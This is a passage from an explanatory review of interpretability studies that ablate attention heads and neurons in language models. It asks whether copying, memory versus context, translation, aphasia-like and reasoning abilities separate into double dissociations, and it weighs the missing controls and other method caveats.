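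The effect of function vector heads depended on the languages. Copying their outputs from the Spanish-to-Italian prompts into the Japanese-to-Chinese prompts did not make Llama-2-7B write Italian. The clear change was to English, which makes up most of the model's training text, so the model might have fallen back on English for other reasons. Exchanging function vector heads worked best on the French and German prompts, where exchanging concept copying heads worked worst. The evidence would be more convincing if both effects were strong for the same languages.

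### What the heads' weights contain

Researchers can also study what a head writes without removing the head, by examining its value and output matrices. Feucht and colleagues multiplied the two matrices of each concept-copying head and summed the products into a single matrix. Applying this matrix to the vector for the last part of "cardinals" yielded words about sport, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the surrounding text.

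Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the same method on analogies. If vectors capture meaning well, subtracting "Greece" from the vector for "Athens" and adding "China" should give a result close to "Beijing". This worked 47% of the time with Llama-2-7B's ordinary vectors, and 80% of the time after the team applied the matrix from the top 80 concept copying heads. A matrix from 80 token copying heads was better for analogies about spelling, such as "dance" is to "dancing" as "code" is to "coding".

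Combining all the model's heads gave worse results on most of the tasks, so the improvement did not come from using attention weights in general. The two sets of heads evidently write different kinds of information. The study covers only the model in which the ablations gave the clearest results, and it comes from the same research group.

### How well the result meets the checks

The most serious gap is that Feucht and colleagues did not remove random heads for comparison. Each set of heads partly serves as a control for the other. Removing the same number of token copying heads hardly affects translation, so losing that many heads isn't enough to make translation fail. But concept copying heads are mostly in early-to-middle layers, while token copying heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. If translation is especially sensitive to damage in the early-to-middle layers, removing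 random heads there could have a similar effect to removing concept copying heads.

This is more of a concern because the ablation was large. In Llama-2-7B, the gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest after 80 concept copying heads were removed, about 8% of the total. Removing a random tenth of the heads did considerable general damage to most of Yang and colleagues' smaller models. Nonsense copying survived in Llama-2-7B, which is some evidence against such damage, but that ability may need little from the layers in question.

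Some tests are also more similar than others to the tasks the team used to choose the heads. Giving an antonym has little in common with completing a name among random tokens, the task used to choose the concept copying heads, so it is informative that removing those heads makes the model worse at antonyms. Copying nonsense is nearly the same task as the one used to choose the token copying heads, so removing them was expected to harm it. It is more informative that the model could still translate without them.

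Each score is a percentage of the intact model's accuracy on the same task, so small changes look large when that accuracy is low. Llama-2-7B was poor at synonyms even when intact, so translation is the better test. The team did not measure how well the damaged models predicted ordinary text, although the fluent paraphrases suggest that Llama-2-7B could still do so. They also used only mean ablation, so it is unknown whether replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with outputs from other prompts would produce the same pattern.

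The pattern varied across the four models, all of which have about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Departure from the clear pattern |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None on the main tasks |
| Llama-3-8B | Changing to capital letters seems to use both kinds of head |
| OLMo-2-7B | Removing concept copying heads also harms nonsense copying |
| Pythia-6.9B | Removing token copying heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms |

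Extra damage to the other ability suggests that the two sets of heads are less separate in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which fits the greater overlap between their lists. It does not by itself rule out a double dissociation, since the effects can still cross. Feucht and colleagues had no good explanation for Pythia, but they note that it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. If so, the separation develops with training rather than following from the transformer's design.

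The separation also depends on word length, and was clearer for words of two or three tokens. When the team repeated the experiment in Llama-2-7B with one-token French words, removing concept copying heads harmed translation less. In a one-token word, the next token and the end of the word are the same position, so token copying heads may help with its meaning. Part of the original result may therefore reflect how the model's vocabulary splits words into tokens.

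Both abilities are also forms of copying. Whether the model has to translate the tenth word or repeat it, it must work out which item comes next and find it in the earlier list. The two tasks could share many of the same components and differ only in what the model takes from the item. As with Chater's two people with allergies, that difference alone could produce the crossed result. The experiment is good evidence that Llama-2-7B has partly separate ways of copying form and meaning, which is a narrower claim than saying that memory and understanding are separate.

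### A later test with pronouns

No independent group appears to have repeated the word-list ablations. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) used the team's list of induction heads in Llama-2-7B to study repetition, but did not test the list itself. The closest test is in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). It gave the model short texts about two people, such as a technician referred to as "he" and a customer referred to as "she", and had it choose the pronoun in another sentence about the technician.

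Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that link an occupation to its pronoun, which they treated as concept copying, and heads that repeat the most recent pronoun, which they treated as token copying. They used 50 examples to identify each set and 50 others to test it, setting the heads' outputs to zero at the last token. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random heads. The table shows accuracy before and after ablation.

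| Model | Concept copying heads removed | Correct answers | Change with random heads | Token copying heads removed | Correct answers | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100 → 96 | −4 | 21 | 48 → 76 | −4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94 → 16 | −7 | 72 | 80 → 44 | −22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80 → 16 | 0 | 41 | 34 → 8 | −1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98 → 70 | 0 | 61 | 68 → 64 | 0 |
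| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98 → 86 | −2 | 49 | 80 → 64 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88 → 30 | −7 | 1 | 46 → 90 | −5 |

(For token copying in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the paper also gives changes of +40 and −36 points, which do not match these scores.)

In five of the six models, removing a few concept copying heads did more harm than removing random heads, though the margin in Gemma-2-9B was only ten percentage points, or five answers. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to a model in which Feucht and colleagues had found a fairly clear separation. Token copying was spread over many more heads. Removing 61 of them from OLMo-2-13B lowered its score by only two answers out of 50.

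Removing token copying heads raised accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in Qwen2.5-7B removing a single head was enough. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two routes compete, and that without the token copying heads the models relied more on who the pronoun belonged to. If the routes compete, translation might still work without token copying heads partly because those heads had been interfering with it, and the translation score would then understate any harm from removing them.

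The study includes the random controls that the word-list experiment lacked, but it uses a different task. Each pronoun is a single token, so these concept copying heads may not be the ones that would complete "waxwing". Trinley and colleagues also report the effect of removing each set of heads only on the kind of test used to identify that set. A crossed comparison would need to measure how removing the concept copying heads affects token copying, and how removing the token copying heads affects concept copying.

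## Heads for context and memory, and other opposed pairs

In Trinley and colleagues' pronoun test, removing some heads improved the model's answers, apparently because those heads had been competing with others. Such competition can produce what looks like a double dissociation. In the best-known experiment on stored knowledge and the prompt, every question makes the two compete.

### Paris or Rome

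A model that reads "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" can answer "Paris" from its weights or "Rome" from the prompt. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used such prompts to look for *memory heads*, which recall the stored answer, and *context heads*, which take the answer from the prompt. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement, so the model always had both answers available.

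They first traced where the answers came from in GPT-2 XL, a larger model than GPT-2 small, by blocking attention from the last token. When the model answered "Paris", blocking its attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely, and blocking its attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely. The stored answer therefore seems to reach the last token partly through the country's name, and the false answer through the city's name.

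To score a head's support for the prompt's answer, the team ran the model on the same prompt with the city blanked out. They copied the head's output from that run into a run on the full prompt, while keeping the other heads' outputs fixed. The score is

score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the intact run − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] with the head's output replaced

For example, if the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 in the intact run and 0.5 and 0.4 after the replacement, the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. To score support for the stored answer, the team blanked out the country instead and swapped the two answers in the formula.

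They then zeroed the heads that worked most strongly against the answer they wanted, usually about 5% of all heads. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer, averaged over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters.

| | Stored answer | Prompt's answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 49.7 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| Heads working against the stored answer removed | 93.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
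| Heads working against the prompt's answer removed | 7.8 | 88.8 | 3.4 |

### Why competing answers mislead

The effects cross by a huge margin in both columns, as the first of the five checks requires. But the columns do not measure two separate abilities, because the model gives only one answer to each question. When it stops answering "Paris", it is likely to answer "Rome" instead.

Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers and each has a score of 5, so each has a probability of 50%. Removing a head that contributed 2 to "Paris" lowers that score to 3. Softmax then raises the probability of "Rome" to 88%, even though its score has not changed and the model has not become better at using the prompt.

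A single mechanism that controls how much the model relies on the prompt over its memory would also produce the whole table. Reducing that reliance would give the second row, and increasing it would give the third. Neither removal lowered both scores, so the results can't rule out such a mechanism. The method for choosing heads can't rule it out either, because it scores heads based on the gap between the two answers. A head that raises "Rome" and a head that lowers "Paris" can therefore get the same selection score.

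Replacing a head's outputs with zeros could exaggerate the swing. In Ahmad and colleagues' analysis, zeroing a component can reverse its signal instead of removing it. A head that favoured "Paris" might then favour "Rome", which would push the model further than losing the head's information.

Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but the heads also affected questions about official languages, countries and continents. In Llama-2-13B, removing heads raised the share of stored answers about official languages from 1.6% to 71.2%. The effect did not always transfer as strongly or cleanly. In OPT-1.3B, a removal meant to increase use of the prompt instead lowered the share of prompt answers about continents from 80.8% to 44.1%. Stored answers also fell, to 1.6%, so more than half of the answers came from neither source, which suggests that the removal damaged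 the model more generally.

A head's role also depends on how the prompt presents the false answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tested prompts that simply substitute a false answer and prompts that support it in a coherent text. Half of the leading context heads in the first setting acted as memory heads in the second. *Memory vs. Context* (2026), which summarizes this work, notes that the effects of several interventions do not necessarily add up, and that changing one head may not reliably steer a model towards either memory or context. The labels "memory head" and "context head" may therefore describe what a head does in one kind of prompt rather than a fixed function.

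### What a test without conflict needs

Each question should have only one possible source for its answer, so that the prompt and stored knowledge don't compete. Asking "What is the capital of France?" with no preceding text tests stored knowledge. Stating the capital of an invented country and then asking for it tests use of the prompt, because the model has no stored answer. The prompt should give the capitals of several invented countries, because otherwise the model could succeed by repeating the only city mentioned.

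The experimenter would remove each set of heads in turn and score the model on both kinds of question each time. A double dissociation would then consist of two losses, one on each kind of question, and a loss on one would not automatically produce a gain on the other. The stored facts should include both obscure and famous ones.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model recalled a fact from memory, because the model may have copied it from the prompt. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about a capital, it chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. Their attention experiments suggested that it was copying the answer from the true statement instead of recalling it.

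Gema and colleagues used questions without conflict to show that removing retrieval heads spares recall of simple facts. They found only this half of the pattern and had no second set of heads that memory depended on, because removing the heads at the bottom of their ranking did not harm recall of which country a city is in either.

### Questions with and without a passage

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for both sets of heads. They tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. The models answered questions with a passage ("open-book") and without one ("closed-book"). Some passages came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the true answer in a passage with a false one, so a model has to read the passage to give the expected answer. In an example from the paper, a passage describes the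 boxer Mike Tyson as a firefighter.

The team found the heads by *attribution*, which starts from the score of the model's answer and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit among the components that contributed. One backward pass scores every head. For every head, they calculated

D = average credit for false answers taken from passages − average credit for correct closed-book answers

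They counted only positive credit. The 100 heads with the highest values of D are the *in-context heads*, and the 100 with the lowest are the *parametric heads*, named after the parameters that store a model's knowledge. Each set makes up about 10% of Llama's heads.

The main measure was recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. In Llama, the team removed in-context heads for open-book questions and parametric heads for closed-book questions. Removing 20 heads lowered recall by 13.9% to 63.8%, depending on the test, and removing 100 lowered it by 44.3% to 68.7%. Removing random heads made hardly any difference. Removing 20 in-context heads had about as much effect as removing 100 retrieval heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' attention-based method.

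The crucial comparison is what each removal did to the other kind of question.

| | Open-book questions | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| In-context heads removed | Large loss | Some loss |
| Parametric heads removed | Little change, or a slight gain when the passage was false | Large loss |

Closed-book performance fell most when the parametric heads were removed, so the effects appear to cross. This is not a clean double dissociation, because only the parametric heads were selective. Kahardipraja and colleagues report in their conference slides that removing in-context heads also reduces closed-book performance.

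Removing the in-context heads made both open-book and closed-book answers worse. If the removal had only shifted the model's reliance from the prompt to its memory, closed-book answers would have improved or at least got no worse. Such a shift could explain Jin and colleagues' table, but it can't explain this result by itself.

Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that closed-book answers got worse because some in-context heads process the question as well as the passage. To test this, they recorded the outputs of 40 such heads while the model read a biography followed by a question, for example about the person's profession. They then inserted these outputs while the model read another person's biography with no question after it. In 94.75% of cases, Llama responded with the information that the missing question asked for, compared with 18% when the outputs came from random heads. Removing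 heads like these may therefore make closed-book answers worse by removing information about the question, even if the model still stores the answer.

A similar transfer worked for the parametric heads. The team recorded their outputs on an unfinished sentence about the computer scientist John Backus and inserted them into a question about the occupation of the actress Helena Bonham Carter. Llama answered "computer scientist", a mistake that general damage would be unlikely to cause. But the method recovered the first person's details only 35% to 44% of the time in the three models, compared with 7% to 13% for random heads, so the parametric heads probably carry only part of a model's stored information about a person.

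The closed-book questions don't involve conflicting answers, but the open-book questions test more than reading. If the passage is true, the model may be able to answer from memory. If it is false, its answer conflicts with the one in memory, which probably explains why removing parametric heads helped slightly. Passages about invented people would solve both problems.

### Translating into the right language with the right meaning

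A good translation has to be in the right language and keep the meaning of the original. *Translation Heads* looked for heads that serve each requirement, using whole sentences where Feucht and colleagues had used single words. A sentence can meet both requirements, only one, or neither, so meeting one does not rule out meeting the other.

The researchers gave models five example translations and then a new sentence, and corrupted the examples in two ways. To find *language heads*, they replaced the translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. To find *translation heads*, they replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then restored one head at a time to its average output on uncorrupted examples and scored it by how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose, much as Todd and colleagues had scored function vector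 heads.

A sentence has many tokens, so they measured this at the token where good and spoiled examples led to the most different predictions.

In Gemma-3-12B, Lin and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.13 between the top 5% of heads on the two lists, on a scale where identical lists score 1. This means that about 23% of the heads in each set are also in the other. The sets are mostly disjoint, as the paper says, but two random sets of that size would share only about 5%.

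For the ablations, the researchers set heads to zero and told the model in words which languages to translate between. They tested translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions, on about 1,000 sentences. They used three main measures. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation. MetricX-24 uses a neural network to estimate errors on a scale from 0 to 25, and lower is better. For the third measure, a program identified the language of the output.

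Removing just 1% of the heads did substantial damage. The table summarises the effects in Gemma-3-12B, where "quality" covers both BLEU and MetricX-24.

| | From English: quality | From English: language | Into English: quality | Into English: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language heads removed | Collapses | Often wrong or mixed | Declines gradually | Still English |
| Translation heads removed | Declines gradually | Still French in the published examples | Falls drastically | Still English |

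In examples of translation from English to French, removing language heads caused different errors from removing translation heads. Without language heads, the model began a sentence about the astronomer Aristarchus in French and finished it in English, but kept the meaning. Without translation heads, it reduced two sentences about the aim and method of science to one French sentence about understanding the world, and left out the scientific method. Both removals also had effects that did not fit this pattern. Some outputs without translation heads repeated the English source, while one sentence about carbon emissions was translated perfectly.

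These examples suggest a double dissociation between language and meaning, but the scores do not establish one. BLEU penalises a sentence that is half in English even if its meaning is perfect. In translations from English, removing the language heads did more harm to both the choice of language and the measured quality. In translations into English, the model wrote English whichever heads were removed, so its choice of language could not show any difference between them. The researchers attribute this default to the largely English training data.

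The quality scores show a crossed result, but it separates the two directions of translation. Language heads matter more for translating out of English, and translation heads for translating into it. To show that language and meaning are separate, the researchers would need a score for meaning that ignores the output language, such as ratings by bilingual readers.

The paper's reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers showed the model a sentence with no instructions or examples, and added the average outputs that the chosen heads produce on good examples. With only the translation heads' outputs, the model often translated an English sentence correctly, but into Chinese or Spanish instead of the intended French. With only the language heads' outputs, it wrote French but sometimes didn't translate at all. For example, when given a sentence about a naval blockade of Germany,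 it wrote only "Vrai" ("True").

Adding the outputs of 1% of each kind of head gave a BLEU score of 34.9 and a MetricX-24 score of 4.7, close to the 37.5 and 4.1 that the model achieved with five examples. Translation heads' outputs taken from a different pair of languages worked almost as well, except when Wolof was involved. These outputs therefore seem to carry an instruction to preserve meaning that depends little on which languages are used.

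### Content and structure in everyday reasoning

If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. Replacing the painting with a mountain should not change the answer, but replacing "north" with "south" should. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used such replacements to look for *content-sensitive* and *abstraction-sensitive* heads.

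Studdiford and Lupyan asked 142 people and 46 models to choose between two answers in 433 short scenarios. People were right 71% of the time, and irrelevant details strongly affected their answers. In a follow-up set, 79% understood that coffee on a table gets colder when somebody turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave the right answer for stew. Models made many of the same errors, and the researchers wanted to know which heads caused this resemblance.

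For each scenario, they wrote three versions with different irrelevant content and three with a different relation. They copied one head's output at a time from a changed version into the original and measured how much this changed the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. A head was content-sensitive if outputs from the versions with different content had more effect than outputs from the versions with a different relation, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true.

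They then set the top heads of each kind to zero, removing up to half of all heads in Gemma-4-12B. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of heads from outside both sets, drawing five random samples for each number. They mainly measured the correlation between the model's preference for the right answer and the share of people who chose it.

In a regression over all these removals, the correlation was 0.21 lower without content-sensitive heads than without random heads. Across 15 models, it was 0.12 lower. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had no comparable effect. Studdiford and Lupyan say that it did less harm than removing random heads, but subtracting their estimates gives a difference of only about 0.01, and its direction for Gemma-4-12B is the opposite of that for the 15 models together.

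General damage could also lower the correlation, since a model that guesses will not answer as people do. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Gemma-4-12B, because its average preference for the right answer was higher after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing random heads, even though its answers resembled people's less. Across the 15 models, however, that preference was lower after removing content-sensitive heads, so damage remains a possible explanation.

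The experiment supports the claim that content-sensitive heads help make these models' answers resemble people's. It can't show a double dissociation because it measured both removals on the same outcomes, and the abstraction-sensitive heads didn't clearly matter more for any of them. They might matter more for whether the model correctly changes its answer when "north" becomes "south" in new scenarios. Without a test like this, we can't tell whether the abstraction-sensitive heads serve a separate ability that the experiment didn't measure or simply matter little.

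### Applying the five checks

The table applies the checks to the four pairs of head types.

| Check | Memory and context | In-context and parametric | Language and translation | Content- and abstraction-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects cross | Yes, but the answers compete | Apparently, though one removal harms both abilities | Between directions of translation, but not clearly between language and meaning | No second ability tested |
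| Random heads do less | No removal of random heads for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes for resemblance to people, but only for the content-sensitive heads |
| Tests separate from the choice of heads | Partly: chosen on capitals, also tested on other relations | Partly: chosen on one set of questions, also tested on another | Mostly: chosen with examples, tested with instructions on new sentences | No: chosen and tested on the same scenarios |
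| Spared task has room to fall, ordinary text intact | Not established | Not established | No for writing in English, otherwise not established | Not established |
| Other models and methods | Eight models, zeros only | Three models, zeros only | Several models from three families, zeros only | 15 models, zeros only |

The random controls are weaker than they look because none of the three studies that used them describes matching the random heads to the targeted heads by layer. This matters most when the two opposed sets of heads lie in different layers. In-context heads dominate the middle layers, while parametric heads lie mostly before and after them. Content-sensitive heads tend to come earlier than abstraction-sensitive ones.

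Evidence from other ways of finding the heads is mixed. *Translation Heads* applied its method to Llama-2-7B and found that four of the five most important heads from an earlier study of word translation were language heads. But the head that the earlier study ranked first had almost no effect by the *Translation Heads* measure.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they removed may have other functions and that they did not study how removing them affects the model's other abilities. All four studies removed heads only by setting their outputs to zero, so the patterns might change with mean ablation.

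## Attempts to separate broader abilities such as grammar, meaning and reasoning

The head types compared so far do narrow jobs, such as copying a token or choosing an output language. Grammar, meaning and reasoning are much broader, and the evidence that they are separate within models is mixed. Researchers removed attention heads to disrupt either the grammar or the meaning of a model's writing, but the two sets of heads overlapped heavily and removing them also damaged other abilities. Another team altered neurons in the feed-forward blocks instead, and could disrupt language and several kinds of reasoning fairly independently.

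### Searching for heads that produce aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort, in short phrases that often leave out small words and word endings, but they understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little of substance, and they understand others poorly. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to produce both conditions by removing heads from 11 models with 0.8 to 13 billion parameters.

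The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. AphasiaBank, a database of recorded speech, includes recordings of people with and without aphasia doing the same two tasks. The team trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts of these recordings and 259 samples of broken model output. The classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of five classes: ordinary speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a class that combines two other types of aphasia, and "model scrambles", such as endless repetition or stray brackets. The last class is needed because the classifier might otherwise mistake a damaged model's gibberish for aphasia.

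The search for Broca-like heads has three steps, and the search for Wernicke-like heads works the same way.

1. Set the output of each head to zero in turn, have the model answer, and record the classifier's probability of Broca's aphasia. Rank the heads by this probability.
2. Remove the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the probability passes 0.5.
3. Put heads back, singly or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

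The search covered 66 settings, combining 11 models, two requests and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or any aphasia). It succeeded in 54, including 15 of the 22 for Broca's and 17 of the 22 for Wernicke's. In the other 12, the models produced scrambled text.

With 101 of its 1,600 heads removed, Llama-2-13B-chat began its story "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier gave this a 0.89 probability of Broca's aphasia, though the model still answered that it knew the story. With 13 heads removed, Pythia-6.9B explained the sandwich with the words "You have to ask for it!" The classifier also labelled this Broca-like, although it is a complete and grammatical sentence, so it may partly respond to shortness. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers. The classifier did worse on real patients with Wernicke's aphasia, recognising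 only 38% of their transcripts in a test that excluded duplicates.

### Shared heads and general damage

In 13 cases, the search found both a Broca-like and a Wernicke-like set for the same model and request. The two sets shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set. Two random sets of a and b heads from a model with N heads would share ab/N heads on average, which adds up to 165 shared heads across the 13 pairs. The actual total was 517. One pair from Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 220 of these, but the other 12 pairs still shared more than four times as many heads as chance predicts.

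Part of the overlap comes from the search procedure. In Llama-2-13B-chat, about 1,300 heads made no difference to the probability when removed alone, so they tied in the ranking. Both searches added tied heads in the same order, starting from the first layer. When the researchers excluded heads that tied in both rankings, the sets still shared 383 heads, compared with the 156 expected by chance.

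The rankings were also very similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. Most single removals therefore seem to have made the text less like ordinary speech in general, rather than more like one type of aphasia.

The researchers then tested the damaged models on whichever of the two requests the search had not used and on five new prompts from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which adapts a clinical examination for models that only read and write. The removals produced the intended type of aphasia, Broca's or Wernicke's, in only 1 of 184 scored answers. However, across all 54 successful settings, the damaged models answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. In the two Llama-2 models, every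 removal cut accuracy on a world history exam from around 70% to between 20% and 27%, about the level of guessing.

The damage did not follow the pattern seen in patients either. If the sets matched the human conditions, the Broca-like removals should have harmed comprehension less than the Wernicke-like ones. But the model answered fewer of the short questions correctly after the Broca-like removal in nine of the 13 pairs, and more in only two.

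The search probably found sets that happened to give the right kind of answer to one prompt. It could test thousands of sets on a single answer, and a large enough search will turn up unusual lesions by luck, as happened in Plunkett and Bandelow's simulations. Many of the effects were also fragile. The researchers restored the normal output of each head in a set, one at a time, while the model read the prompt. For a median of 83% of the heads in a set, this removed the aphasia-like effect, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambles rather than ordinary speech. Sets found for the same type of aphasia on the two requests often shared heads, but removing only the shared heads never produced that type.

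The same models do contain information that distinguishes the two types. In a separate experiment, the researchers left all the heads in place and added a vector to the residual stream. To calculate the vector, they ran the model on patients' transcripts and ordinary ones, then subtracted one group's average residual stream from the other's. Two experts labelled seven models' answers to new prompts, and the table counts an answer under a label if either expert chose that label.

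| | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Broca vector added | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke vector added | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

These effects cross, and they also appear on prompts that weren't used to choose where or how strongly to add the vector. But each expert chose one label per answer, so more answers in one column means fewer in the others, as with "Paris" and "Rome" in the experiment on memory and context heads. The two vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 would mean the same direction). They share a large component that makes speech sound aphasic and differ in a smaller one.

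### Language and reasoning in feed-forward neurons

Han and colleagues had more success with neurons. They grouped their 46 tasks into four domains, each of which relies on a different network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every task consisted of pairs of questions that differed in one detail. For example, the model had to say how Ali feels after winning a competition, and how Ali feels after losing it.

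For each neuron, the team calculated

score = (activation on the original question − activation on its twin) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron shifts the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron gets a high score only if it responds to the changed detail and its response affects the answer. The team selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. While the model worked on a different task, the team replaced these neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the twin question.

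The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Tasks | Own tasks, own neurons altered | Other domains' tasks, own neurons altered | Own tasks, other domains' neurons altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

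Language shows the clearest separation. Altering language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points, while altering other domains' neurons lowered it by only 0.4. The reasoning domains show the reverse pattern. Social reasoning shows the weakest separation, because the effect of altering its own neurons was not statistically different from that of altering other domains' neurons.

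The team never tested a set of neurons on the task used to choose it, but some tasks within a domain are very similar. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and these include the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". So part of the large effect within a domain may come from a narrow operation that several tasks share.

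The size of the effect also depends on the ablation method. Using the twin question's activations is a form of resample ablation, which can introduce misleading information into a model. The team compared it with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, and the next table gives the fall in accuracy on a domain's own tasks.

| Domain | Twin question's activations | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
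| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The models kept most of each ability when the neurons' values were replaced with averages or zeros. Each domain's neurons matter more to that domain than to others, but they are far from the only part of the model that supports it.

The twin-question method could also miss components that two domains share. For example, a neuron that helps the model read any sum might be equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Swapping its activations between the two questions would then change nothing, even if the model needs the neuron for arithmetic. Replacing its activations with averages or zeros would disrupt such a neuron, but the average fall across domains was still no more than 1.3 points with those methods, so the separation is not just a product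 of the twin questions.

Shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the separation either. GPT-2 small could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, and the same method separated its language neurons from the rest but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If similar wording within each domain were the whole cause, the method should have separated those three in GPT-2 small too.

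### Why heads and neurons gave different answers

The two studies looked for different divisions. Han and colleagues counted both grammar and word meaning as language, so their result does not show that the two are separate. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* looked for a division between broken grammar and empty content. A model could use separate components for language and arithmetic but much the same components for grammar and meaning. That can't fully explain why the results differ, though, because the aphasia-like removals also ruined the world history scores.

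Shared components are an imperfect guide to shared abilities. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared *circuits* for ten tasks in five models. A circuit is a small network of heads and feed-forward blocks that can do a task when the rest of the model is disabled. Circuits for grammar and other aspects of linguistic form shared few components with circuits for reasoning and knowledge, but they also shared few with one another. However, a circuit for one linguistic form task did better on other linguistic form tasks than on reasoning and knowledge tasks. Circuits can evidently do similar work with few components in common, so comparing only their components would miss the relationship.

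A head is also much larger than a neuron, so removing one is more likely to affect several abilities at once, but the choice of unit does not seem to be the main reason for the different results. The aphasia researchers also tried zeroing feed-forward weights, and those searches had the same problem. Across all their methods, only three of the 299 successful sets they checked on the five new TAB prompts gave the intended type an average probability above 0.5.

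Damage to attention and damage to feed-forward blocks have somewhat different effects. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in single attention or feed-forward matrices. They examined 112,426 outputs from five models of about 1 billion parameters each. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and in 59.4% after feed-forward damage. Feed-forward damage more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases and off-topic answers, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and the form of words. This difference is not a division between grammar and meaning, and problems with both came disproportionately from early layers.

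How the researchers chose the components probably matters more. Han and colleagues scored neurons over hundreds or thousands of questions per task, which averages out the quirks of individual prompts. The aphasia search used a single answer and stopped once the classifier's probability crossed a threshold.

The studies also altered different amounts of each model. The six sets for Llama-2-13B-chat contained 4% to 7% of its heads, and the largest set for Pythia-6.9B contained 56%. Han and colleagues altered 0.1% of neurons in their main experiment. When they altered 5% in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 across domains. Percentages of heads and neurons are not directly comparable, but larger interventions make the abilities harder to separate.

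Model size could also contribute, because Han and colleagues' smallest model has 24 billion parameters and the aphasia study's largest has 13 billion. Larger models may be more specialised or harder to damage. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and had to damage several at once. The two main studies' models do not overlap in size, so we cannot tell how much size matters.

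The tests also made different demands. Han and colleagues checked which of two given answers the model gave a higher probability, so a model could score well even if it would have written nonsense on its own. When a model writes its own text, an early mistake becomes part of what it continues from and can spoil everything after it.

Han and colleagues give one example of free writing, in which Qwen2.5-32B compared a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed 5% of the model's neurons, chosen using the language tasks, it got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they chose the 5% using the physical tasks instead, it wrote grammatically but reached wrong conclusions about the rubber band. This looks like a double dissociation, but it is based on one question in one model.

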